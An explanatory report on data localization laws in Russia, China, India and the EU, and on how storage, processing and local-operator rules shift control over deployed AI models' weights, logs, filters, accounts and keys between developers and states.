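# Data localization laws and state control over deployed AI models

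## What localization rules demand and what an AI developer controls

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country's borders. Governments imposed such duties on company accounts, telephone records and bank payments long before companies sold access to AI models. In an OECD study, *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) counted 96 measures in 40 countries as of early 2023. More than two thirds required local storage and also banned sending the data abroad.

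Localization rules now affect AI developers, who usually offer models such as ChatGPT or Claude as online services. The developer keeps the model on servers it owns or rents, so it can see users' requests and cut off their access. That control depends partly on where the servers are and who runs them, and a localization rule may change both or neither.

### Five different demands

The mildest rule lets data flow abroad as long as a copy, updated live or at intervals, stays in the country. *Data Flows and Data Localisation*, from the Indian economic research institute ICRIER, calls this "mirroring". British company law treats accounting records this way. A stricter rule requires the only copy to stay in the country. Australia does roughly this with its national health records, though patients and their clinicians can access them from overseas.

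A requirement to process data in the country covers computing as well as storage. Indonesia's 2019 regulation on electronic systems, as Del Giovane and colleagues read it, requires firms to manage, process and store data in Indonesia unless the storage technology is unavailable there. Their definition of localization covers data "stored and/or processed" domestically. The difference between storing and processing is small for an accounting archive but large for AI, because inference (running a trained model to answer a request) is processing.

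The remaining two demands concern who runs and owns the infrastructure. A state may insist on a local operator, a domestic company that runs the servers or holds the licence. In China, the Chinese data center company 21Vianet, rather than Microsoft, obtained the newly required cloud licence in 2017. A state may also want the facilities to be locally owned. Having a data center on national soil does not guarantee this, though people often assume it does. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that a local storage rule does not stop foreign entities from accessing and managing the data.

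*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. It found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, while domestic companies operated 11%. These figures are rough because investment is a proxy for computing capacity and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Even with full local ownership, the nationality of the company that supplies the chips would remain a dependency. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, takes this dependency from earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues.

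Two governments can therefore claim authority over the same server. The host state can claim it because the server is on its territory, and the home state can claim it because its law governs the developer as a company. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Whether a legal claim gives a state actual control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and agreements between the states.

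### Why states ask for it

Privacy is the reason for data localization most familiar to the public. Data stored at home stay under domestic privacy law, and some governments also want to keep them from foreign agencies they distrust. Another reason is access, since tax authorities, bank supervisors, police and security services want records they can reach without asking a foreign company or court. These two aims conflict, because local agencies can easily reach a server that is kept from foreign ones. Whether users benefit depends on which government they have more reason to fear.

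A state does not always need to require local storage to get access to data. Denmark dropped its local storage rule for bookkeeping in 2015 and now lets firms keep records abroad if the authorities can access them. The authorities can enforce this condition against a Danish company with an office they can visit, but enforcement would be harder against a foreign service with no staff or assets in the country.

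Protection against losing access to foreign AI models has become a more pressing argument since June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. The paper compares the episode to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of Washington denying access to GPS led Europe to pay for Galileo.

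The risk of losing access to a model is a good reason to keep a working one in the country, but it does little to justify a storage rule, since old conversations are no use without the model. Even a locally hosted model may stop working if it relies on foreign services. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for sharing AI computation among institutions, lists the foreign dependencies that can remain: login, model downloads, keys, telemetry (the usage data a system reports back to its maker) and the services that manage the machines.

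Industrial policy is another motive for localization. China formally designated data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labor, capital and technology, and other governments hope that local storage will build up a domestic computing industry. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, objects that China requires firms to localize their data and seek approval to move them, while nothing comparable limits the state's own access. Del Giovane and colleagues add that a government may cite cybersecurity when its real aim is protectionism, which outsiders find hard to establish. In the business questionnaire they draw on, over 70% of respondents doubted or were unsure that localization served aims such as privacy, security or innovation. Those respondents are hardly neutral, since localization could raise their data management costs by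 15 to 55%.

### The parts of a deployed AI service

"The model" is shorthand for several things that different parties can hold.

The model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model anywhere and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The inference servers load the weights and compute the answers. Their administrator can switch the service off. In an ordinary set-up, the administrator can also read prompts, outputs and weights in memory, because the server has to decrypt them to process them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware that keeps data and code encrypted while in use.

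Logs record what users asked and what the model answered. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of automatic classifiers, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. A developer can use such logs to find a customer who is writing malware, and a government could use them to find a dissident. Safety filters are separate programs that check prompts and outputs, and whoever runs them can loosen them or add new topics to block. The account system shows who is using the service and lets whoever controls it suspend users.

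New weights, filters and security fixes arrive through the update channel, so whoever controls it can repair faults, alter the model, or let it go out of date. The last point of control is the cryptographic keys. Cloudflare's *Balancing data sovereignty and AI* is a vendor's page, but it correctly states that the location of the keys determines where data exist in readable form.

Four questions about the developer's control follow from this list:

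- Can it still enforce its usage policy, the rules on what its model may be used for? That takes accounts, filters and some way to withdraw service.
- Can it still monitor misuse? That takes logs, or at least automatic checks whose results it can see.
- Can it keep the weights secure? That turns on the servers and the keys.
- Can it refuse a government's demands? A company cannot hand over what it does not hold, but neither can it refuse on behalf of an operator who holds the thing instead. Staff, property or a licence in the host state also give officials something to threaten.

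### Five hosting arrangements

Developers and their customers combine these parts in five main ways, here in rough order of how much the developer gives up.

When a model is served from abroad, the developer keeps everything outside the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers of the company's own programming interface (API) can choose between inference in the United States and inference wherever capacity is available, but storage is only in the United States. Customers who need another region can use cloud platforms that offer one.

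With *local storage*, the developer keeps customers' content on disks in the chosen country but may run the model elsewhere. OpenAI sells this to API customers for India, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other countries. It is an example of data residency, which is a contractual offer rather than a legal duty, though customers often buy it to meet one.

In *developer-run local inference*, the model runs in the host state on infrastructure the developer still controls. OpenAI offers in-region inference for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates.

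*Local operator.* A domestic company runs the service. The clearest example is a cloud platform rather than an AI model. According to Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China*, Microsoft licenses its technology to 21Vianet, which operates the service and signs the contracts with customers. Microsoft acknowledges that the Chinese version lacks some features of its global cloud. In AI, OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector, planned for 2026, through Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that uses Microsoft's technology.

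*Customer-held weights.* The model runs on machines at the customer's premises. How much control the developer gives up varies widely. Google Cloud sells a version of its Gemini model that runs on the customer's own hardware inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed compartments that must keep proving to Google that nobody has tampered with them. If the connection drops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, they shut down until it returns. Google also sells an "air-gapped" version, which Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes as fully disconnected. Developers give up the most control with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated networks with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate.

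The usual holders are these, though a contract can shift any of them:

| | Served from abroad | Local storage | Developer-run local inference | Local operator | Customer-held weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, abroad | Developer, abroad | Developer, in host state | Operator | Customer, sometimes sealed |
| Inference servers | Developer, abroad | Developer, abroad | Developer, in host state | Operator | Customer |
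| Prompt and output logs | Developer, abroad | Developer, in host state; sometimes a copy abroad | Developer, mostly in host state | Operator | Customer |
| Safety filters | Developer | Developer | Developer | Operator, with developer's software | Customer |
| Accounts | Developer | Developer | Developer | Operator | Customer |
| Update channel | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer supplies, operator installs | Developer supplies, if connected |
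| Keys | Developer | Developer or customer | Developer or customer | Operator or developer | Customer; developer if sealed |

The order is approximate, because a sealed machine that stops working without Google's approval may leave the developer more control than a licence to a local operator who administers everything.

### When a rule about data moves the weights

Most localization rules cover records such as personal data, accounts and health files. Model weights are not records of that kind, so a developer can meet a rule that only requires local storage by putting a database in the country, without moving the model.

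Processing rules, by contrast, require a copy of the model's weights in the country, because the prompt may not leave and the server that answers it needs the weights. A total ban on transfers has the same effect even if it doesn't mention processing. The OECD notes that such a ban amounts in practice to a requirement to store and process data locally. A local-operator rule can also bring the weights into the country if the operator must run the model rather than just resell access to it.

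Commercial pressure can bring inference, and with it model weights, into a region even when no law requires it. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced local storage in February of that year. In January 2026 the company added the option of keeping inference in Europe for eligible business, education and healthcare customers of ChatGPT. The developer still chooses which models' weights to move. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 for API processing in the Emirates, while API customers in Europe can use the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Caution about the weights or a shortage of chips might explain the difference.

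### One prompt, two routes

Suppose an insurance clerk in Mumbai uploads a claim as a PDF and asks ChatGPT for a summary. Her employer has an Enterprise account with storage in India. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI may check her login, extract the text from the PDF and route the request on servers outside India. The text then goes to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model. OpenAI does not promise local inference in India, so these chips and the model's weights can be in another country. The summary comes back to Mumbai, and OpenAI stores the file, the conversation and the backups in India.

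OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* says that if a customer chooses a region outside the United States, the company will also keep a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for a limited time, for safety monitoring and enforcement.

Suppose a colleague in Abu Dhabi uploads the same PDF from an Enterprise account with both storage and inference in the Emirates. Her login may still go abroad. The PDF may too, because OpenAI guarantees the location only of work done on GPUs, and text extraction runs on ordinary processors. But the model reads the text and writes the summary on chips in the Emirates, so a copy of its weights must be there as well. GPT-5.2 is the only model that OpenAI offers for ChatGPT on these terms in the Emirates. Someone who stole the disks in India would get customers' conversations, which they would have to decrypt, while a thief in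 Abu Dhabi could also steal the model.

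## What the laws of Russia and China require

In the Mumbai and Abu Dhabi examples, a contract determined where the data and the model went, but statutes determine much more of this in Russia and China. These statutes set out what officials may demand from a foreign AI developer, though a government can leave a power unused for years or fail to get what it demands.

### Personal data in Russia

Russia passed its main data localization law, No. 242-FZ, in July 2014, and it took effect in September 2015. It amended the Personal Data Law to require companies that collect Russian citizens' data to record, store, update and retrieve it using databases in Russia. It also let the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, block offending sites after a court ruling, as it did with LinkedIn in 2016.

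The original wording required companies to use Russian databases but did not clearly forbid them from also using foreign ones. An amendment in force since 1 July 2025 replaced that requirement with a ban on recording or storing Russians' personal data in databases outside the country when collecting it. The exceptions are narrow and include journalism and court cases.

The ban applies when personal data is collected. A company may later transfer a copy abroad if it notifies Roskomnadzor. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) warn that a company may breach the ban if a foreign AI service collects personal data directly into a foreign database, and that using such a service may count as a cross-border transfer.

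Suppose a woman in Moscow types her name and symptoms into a chatbot that runs in Virginia. If the first record of her message is a log in Virginia, the developer risks breaking the ban in Russia's Personal Data Law. The developer could instead store the message in a database in Moscow, notify Roskomnadzor, and then send the text to Virginia for an answer. On this reading, the law requires a database in Russia but not a copy of the model there. But Roskomnadzor can forbid the transfer, and the developer would then have to run the model in Russia or stop serving her.

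Russia's administrative code sets the fine for a company at 1 to 6 million rubles for a first offence and 6 to 18 million for a repeat. The maximum is a little over $200,000, so blocking is a bigger threat to a large foreign company.

### Messages, encryption and local offices

Russia's information law defines an "organizer of information dissemination" as anyone who runs software that lets internet users receive, send or process messages. Roskomnadzor keeps a register of these services, most of them messengers, social networks and similar sites. A registered service must store users' messages in Russia, along with records of who sent them, and give both to the security services on request. Since 2016 it has also had to give the FSB, the domestic security service, the means to decode encrypted messages.

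Whether a chatbot falls into this category is open to interpretation, though chatbots do process users' messages. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted messenger can tell the FSB that it does not hold the keys, but an AI developer on the register normally could not, because its servers need the prompts in readable form.

A 2021 law, No. 236-FZ, applies to foreign sites and apps that have more than 500,000 Russian users a day and meet at least one other condition, such as publishing in Russian or taking money from Russian customers. Their owners must open a branch, a representative office or a Russian subsidiary that answers for them in court. If they refuse, the authorities can ban advertising on the site, stop payments to it, remove it from search results, and finally slow it down or block it.

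A popular foreign chatbot could easily meet these conditions. The law does not require servers or model weights, but officials could use the office as leverage for other demands.

### How the ban on foreign AI services disappeared

In March 2026 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law covering almost the whole field of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law on Fundamentals* classes it as a data localization requirement. The draft based some duties on the number of users, according to Soloviova's *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (2026). The owner of an AI service with more than 100,000 Russian users a day would have had to check that synthetic content was labeled, and label or delete any that wasn't. The owner of a service with more than 500,000 would also have had the duties of an organizer of information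 dissemination. This would have settled whether the largest chatbots must store conversations in Russia and help the FSB read them.

The draft was stricter still for critical infrastructure, where it would have allowed only models on a state register of "trusted" models. It also provided for bans and restrictions on AI services supplied from abroad. The critics in T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* saw control over people's questions and the answers they receive as the central issue.

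Much of the opposition came from closer to the government. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that lawyers, businesses and even government-related organizations criticized the poor drafting and the wide new powers for officials. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code.

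By June the government had a much narrower bill. *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026), published in the newspaper *Izvestia* on 22 June, reported that the final version no longer banned foreign models. The lower house passed it on 8 July, and President Putin signed it on 26 July as Law No. 243-FZ. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and most of the rules that matter to developers follow on 1 March 2027.

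The ban could return. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that the drafters left cross-border models to later regulations. The law firm Firm.One, in the Association of European Businesses in Russia's briefing *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), lists the March draft among the federal laws that officials were still working on in July.

### Sovereign and national models

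Law 243-FZ covers "large foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. This threshold is low enough to include models that can run on a laptop. The law creates two categories of these models, "sovereign" and "national", whose developers can get state support and access to government data for training. They may also get a protected market. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government may name uses for which only sovereign or national models are allowed, with government information systems as the main example.

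The requirements differ as follows:

| | Sovereign model | National model | Other models, including foreign ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company under Russian control | Company under Russian control | Anyone |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open licence | Allowed |
| Where the model answers requests and stores data | Russian-owned data centers in Russia | Russian-owned data centers in Russia | No general rule in the AI law |
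| Values check | Required | Required | Not required |
| Uses the government reserves | Allowed | Allowed, unless reserved for sovereign models alone | Barred, except in existing systems until September 2032 |

The AI law's data center rule goes well beyond Law 242-FZ. Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that the Personal Data Law covers only personal data and does not restrict who owns the building where a database is kept. The AI law covers all the data and requires the data center to have a Russian owner. It also requires the model to compute its answers in Russia, so the weights must be there. A foreign cloud company's data center in Moscow would satisfy the older law but not the AI law.

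"Russian control" means that the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half of the votes in the company. According to Denuo, this could allow joint ventures with a foreign minority partner. That may change, as Firm.One notes a proposal to treat AI as a strategic industry, which would require foreign investors to seek government approval for deals.

Even a joint venture would leave the foreign partner with little say over the model. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the Russian developer must determine and modify a national model's essential characteristics, such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. A closed model like GPT or Claude, which a foreign company updates from abroad, therefore cannot qualify. A foreign model can serve as a base only if its developer has given up control of it,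 as with an open licence that lets the Russian company change the model as it likes. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### The values check

To gain either status, a model must comply with Russian law and with the "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" listed in a presidential decree. The law lets the government set the procedure. In late November 2026 the ministry published draft rules, due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

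TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) describes rules developed by Russia's digital ministry for testing whether AI models conform to traditional values. A state research body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, would test the models at public expense. The developer would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the testers unlimited access to the model's API. The testers would compare the model's answers with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as graders.

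This account describes no requirement that the developer hand over the weights. With unlimited API access, the state's testers could still search at length for questions on which a model departs from the official line. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that in August the ministry was working with the FSB on an earlier, broader scheme, in which developers would also disclose their filtering mechanisms and laboratories would try to get around the safeguards.

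Russian officials defend the check as protection against foreign influence. According to TV Rain, Putin has argued that a model trained on "alien values" quietly suggests them to its users. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that the criteria were meant to encourage the use of Russian AI in critical fields. These arguments partly reflect an ordinary wish not to run government offices on a system that another country can alter or withdraw.

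The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* describes the check as an extension of censorship. The law doesn't list forbidden prompts, but Russia already punishes speech about the war in Ukraine, and developers who want the status have reason to make their models refuse more than the law requires. Deputy Minister Alexander Shoitov gave this reading some support in April, when he said that AI should have mechanisms to censor both users' questions and the answers.

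### What binds a foreign developer in Russia

A foreign developer that does not seek sovereign or national status does not have to undergo the check or follow the data center rule. It may still fall under Law 243-FZ, because the final text also covers large models made available to users in Russia, as Kuteynikov and Popovets note. Its duties would then be light. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) says that by 1 March 2027 owners of large models should make it possible to label generated audio, video and images as AI-made, and should tell users who owns the output and on what terms they may use it. The authorities have not yet set penalties. According to Pepeliaev Group, only developers of sovereign and national models must secure the model, write operating rules and keep technical documentation.

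The AI law alone does not require a foreign developer to store prompts in Russia, run its model there or find a Russian operator. The older laws remain in force, however, and a service with a large Russian audience could have to keep a database in Russia under the Personal Data Law and open an office there under the 2021 law.

The larger effect may come through customers, because once the government reserves a use for Russian models, organizations in that field will have to replace foreign ones. Systems that already contain a large model on 1 March 2027 have until 1 September 2032 to comply, provided they store and process their data in Russia.

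The condition covers processing, so a Russian ministry that sends its documents to a model abroad through a foreign developer's API does not meet it. The ministry could comply by running an open-weight foreign model on its own servers. To keep such a customer until 2032, a foreign developer would have to place a copy of its weights in Russia, although no article requires this.

The government has yet to publish a list of reserved uses, which will determine how much of the market the law closes. Агентство «Москва»'s *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* reports that the law also allows later laws and presidential acts to set special conditions for models used in defence, state security and police surveillance.

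### Storage and export rules in China

China's localization rules are in three national laws. Article 37 (in the original numbering) of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect or generate there. The authorities designate which systems count as critical, in fields such as energy, finance and transport. Operators need a business reason and a government security assessment to send any of this data abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 extends the export controls on important data to other companies. Important data is roughly data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, and the authorities work out the details sector by sector.

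The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, matters more for a chatbot. Under Article 40, a company must store personal information in China once the amount it handles exceeds a threshold set by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). CAC rules from March 2024 generally require a security assessment before a company exports personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Companies that export less can often use a standard contract or a certificate instead. The law also applies to foreign companies that serve people in China from abroad, and Article 53 requires them to have an office or representative there.

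A popular chatbot would soon pass these thresholds. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and bank accounts, and Chinese law treats both as sensitive information. Sending a prompt with such details to a foreign server for inference is an export. The CAC's guidance also counts viewing data stored in China from abroad as an export, so a developer's safety team in San Francisco could need clearance to read logs in Shanghai.

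None of the three laws bans inference abroad outright. But a developer whose whole service relies on continuously sending personal data out of China needs the regulator's permission to keep it running. Running the model in China removes the need for that permission and puts the weights on Chinese territory.

### Who may see data stored in China

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. Under the Data Security Law, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence.

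The ban covers a chatbot's logs once they are on a server in China, so each further duty to store data locally adds to the data that foreign police cannot obtain without Beijing's consent. China can defend this as a normal claim of jurisdiction, because many governments want foreign investigators to use treaty channels instead of sending orders directly to companies. But a developer whose home government demands the same logs may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

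Chinese agencies have much easier access. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security organs when they are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when the same agencies collect data for those purposes. Article 18 of the 2015 Counterterrorism Law requires internet and telecom companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption in terrorism cases.

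China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the most disputed text. Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Critics read these articles as a general power to order any Chinese company to spy. The Chinese government replies that the law also obliges the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations (Article 8).

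The text partly supports each reading. It does not specify any kind of help, so it neither mentions nor excludes model weights. If a company obstructs intelligence work, the people responsible may be warned or briefly detained, and serious cases may be prosecuted. People may report abuses by the agencies, but the law provides no procedure for contesting a request in court before complying.

These duties may not apply to a foreign developer's parent company, but they do apply to its Chinese subsidiary and to any Chinese company that runs the service for it. If that company holds the logs and the weights, it must answer the request, and the duty of secrecy may stop it from telling the developer.

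### Licences for clouds and registration for chatbots

Two further sets of rules govern who may run an AI service in China, and the first comes from telecom law. A company that rents out computing power over the internet needs a data center licence, and China did not generally open this business to foreign investors when it joined the World Trade Organization. It has capped foreign ownership at half in many other online services. Foreign cloud companies therefore work through Chinese licence holders. 21Vianet runs Microsoft's cloud in China, and Sinnet and NWCD run Amazon's. Apple handed its Chinese iCloud accounts to a company in Guizhou province in 2018. China has begun to relax the restriction through a pilot, launched in 2024, that lets wholly foreign-owned companies run data centers in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen.

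China also regulates AI directly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The content of these services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state. Providers must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms if their service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers public chatbots, which must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch.

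TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024, shows what registration involved. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. They also needed a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A provider that built its service on another company's foundation model had to use a registered one. Chinese law requires a public chatbot to pass a values test before it opens, while Russia requires such a test only for developers who want a privileged status.

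Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to warn or suspend that person, keep records and report to the authorities. A developer's usage policy may forbid much of the same conduct, such as fraud, but Chinese law also prohibits political speech that the developer would allow elsewhere. Article 19 lets inspectors ask for explanations of the training data and algorithms, and requires the provider to give them technical and data support.

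### Why a foreign developer needs a Chinese partner

A foreign AI company that tries to operate under these laws without a local partner will find that it needs one, although no article explicitly requires it.

An American developer that offered its chatbot to the Chinese public from abroad would be operating without registration, and Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have non-compliant foreign services blocked. Exporting data on the scale of a public chatbot would also need the CAC's approval.

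It could set up a Chinese subsidiary instead. The subsidiary would need a telecom licence for the service, and limits on foreign ownership may force it to take a Chinese co-owner to get one. It would have to rent computing power from a licensed Chinese company unless it could use one of the pilot zones. It would also have to register a foreign model and convince the CAC that the model gives acceptable answers on Chinese politics. The Interim Measures do not forbid this arrangement. Article 23 only requires foreign investors in generative AI to follow the investment laws and get the necessary permits, though every step depends on an official's discretion.

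A Chinese partner already has the licence and the data center. If it also has a registered model, the foreign company does not need to bring its own. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for a model to use in its AI features in China.

If the foreign developer supplies the model, its Chinese partner is likely to hold the accounts, prompts and logs, and the weights will be stored on machines that the partner runs or rents out. The developer can try to regain some control by contract or by sealing the weights in special hardware, but the partner must obey Chinese law even when it conflicts with the contract.

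Services for businesses face fewer restrictions. The Interim Measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a carmaker in Shanghai can let its own engineers use an unregistered foreign model. The data laws still apply to what the engineers type into it.

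## What the laws of India and the European Union require

Neither India nor the European Union has a general law requiring companies to keep personal data within its borders, but a good deal of data stays there anyway. In India this is mostly because of sector regulators and government purchasing terms. In the EU it is because the law makes it difficult to send data abroad and some countries add rules for sensitive public data. A foreign AI developer can serve many customers in both places from servers abroad, but banks, insurers and ministries often need a service hosted locally.

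### Payment data in India

In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave banks and payment companies six months to move their payment records into the country. Its *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) requires them to store the data "in a system only in India", though they may also store the foreign part of a cross-border payment abroad. The bank said it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the records, which some operators kept elsewhere. It has since barred several foreign card networks that broke the rule from taking new customers.

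The Reserve Bank of India requires companies to store payment data in India. In its FAQ on the rule, the bank allows them to process payments abroad if they delete the data there and bring it back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The rule also applies to the vendors that payment companies hire, and it covers names, account details and passwords as well as transactions. A company needs the bank's approval to share the data with a foreign regulator.

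Suppose an Indian payment company uses an AI model in Virginia to check each payment for fraud. If the Reserve Bank accepts this as payment processing, the weights can stay in Virginia, but the developer must delete the prompts within a day. OpenAI can keep its abuse monitoring logs for 30 days, which would break the rule. So a storage rule can take away the records a developer uses to detect misuse, even if it leaves the developer in full control of its model. But the Reserve Bank wrote its answers with payment networks in mind, and it might not treat a fraud check by a chatbot company as payment processing.

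A similar rule applies to the employer of the insurance clerk in Mumbai who asked ChatGPT to summarize a claim. According to Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, insurers must keep their records of Indian policies and claims in data centers in India. That would explain why her employer pays for Indian storage. It is less clear whether the rule allows the copy that OpenAI keeps in the United States for safety monitoring.

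Other regulators have been more flexible. The securities regulator requires the firms it supervises to keep their cloud data, including logs, in India, but it suspended a second localization rule in December 2024 after the industry objected. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, tells companies to keep 180 days of system logs in the country, but it accepts logs stored abroad if the company can produce them within a reasonable time, much as Denmark does with bookkeeping records.

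### India's new data protection law

Outside these sectors, companies can export most data fairly easily. Tampi's *Data localisation is not a binary question* explains that under rules from 2011, a company may send sensitive personal data abroad if the recipient protects it to the same standard and either the person has consented or a contract requires the transfer.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will replace those rules in stages. The electronics ministry (MeitY) published the rules under the Act in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 submissions, according to the government's press office, PIB. The provisions setting up a regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect immediately. A year later came the provisions on "consent managers", companies through which people can give and withdraw consent. Most of the duties relevant to AI developers start on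 14 May 2027, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*.

The ministry has considered applying the rules sooner. Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026) reports a January 2026 proposal to apply the rules on transfers and government information requests immediately, while IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, cites press reports of a cut in the compliance period from 18 months to 12. Neither change seems to have happened. In September, Dhumal still expected the transfer rules to take effect around May 2027 and criticized lawyers who were already rewriting contracts as if they applied (*The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*). India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) later described an order on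 audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

Once the transfer rules start, companies will be free to send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted. Section 16 of the Act gives the government the power to restrict countries and leaves stricter laws, such as the payment rule, in place (Indian Kanoon, *Section 16 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). Dhumal writes that the government had not published a list of restricted countries as of September 2026. In *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*, Kazia and Kittane (2026) advise companies to keep personal data off AI servers in any country the government restricts.

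MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) add two further powers. One, in Rule 15, lets the government set conditions on making exported data available to a foreign state or to anyone that state controls. If India used this power, the US government could order an American developer to hand over Indian users' prompts while an Indian condition forbade the developer to do so.

Rule 13 could force a developer to bring its model to India. It applies to "significant data fiduciaries", companies that the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the personal data they handle and the risk to national security. On the advice of a committee of officials, the government may specify personal data that these companies must not send out of India. The ban also covers traffic data, the records of where that data went.

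Suppose the government designated a large chatbot company and specified health data as data that must stay in India. If a man in Pune described his symptoms, the company could not send his message abroad for an answer, so it would need a model in India. Because users can type anything, it would also have to identify such messages before they left the country. It could run a filter in India, but answering all its Indian users from India might be simpler. The government cannot impose this restriction under Rule 13 before May 2027.

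### Logs and government requests in India

Two other rules affect privacy and government access, wherever the servers are. Rule 8 will require companies to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, even if the user deletes her account. A company that hires another firm to process data will have to make sure that firm keeps these records too. An Indian insurer that uses ChatGPT would therefore need OpenAI to keep records much longer than its usual 30 days.

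Rule 23 lets officials demand information from companies for purposes that include national security. They can also forbid a company from telling the person concerned if disclosure might harm the country's security or sovereignty. The rule doesn't mention model weights, and its security purpose concerns the state's use of personal data, so it would be a poor basis for demanding a model. The rule does cover prompts, even those the developer stores in Virginia.

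India can also act against AI content without a hosting rule. Kazia and Kittane recount that in January 2026, MeitY gave the social network X 72 hours to act against sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok. The ministry relied on existing internet law and addressed X, which offered Grok to users, rather than xAI, which developed it.

### Government cloud terms and commercial choice

Indian ministries buy cloud services from a list of approved providers. The list had 30 providers in September 2026, according to IANS's *India's cloud data capacity projected to grow nearly 4-5 times by 2030* (2026). They include Indian companies such as Jio and Tata Consultancy Services, and the Indian subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to MeitY's 2017 guidelines for departments on cloud contracts, approved providers guarantee that they will keep services and data in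 India.

A ministry that buys a foreign AI model on these terms therefore needs the model's weights to be in India. An American company can still own and operate the data center, which Russia's rules for sovereign and national models would not allow.

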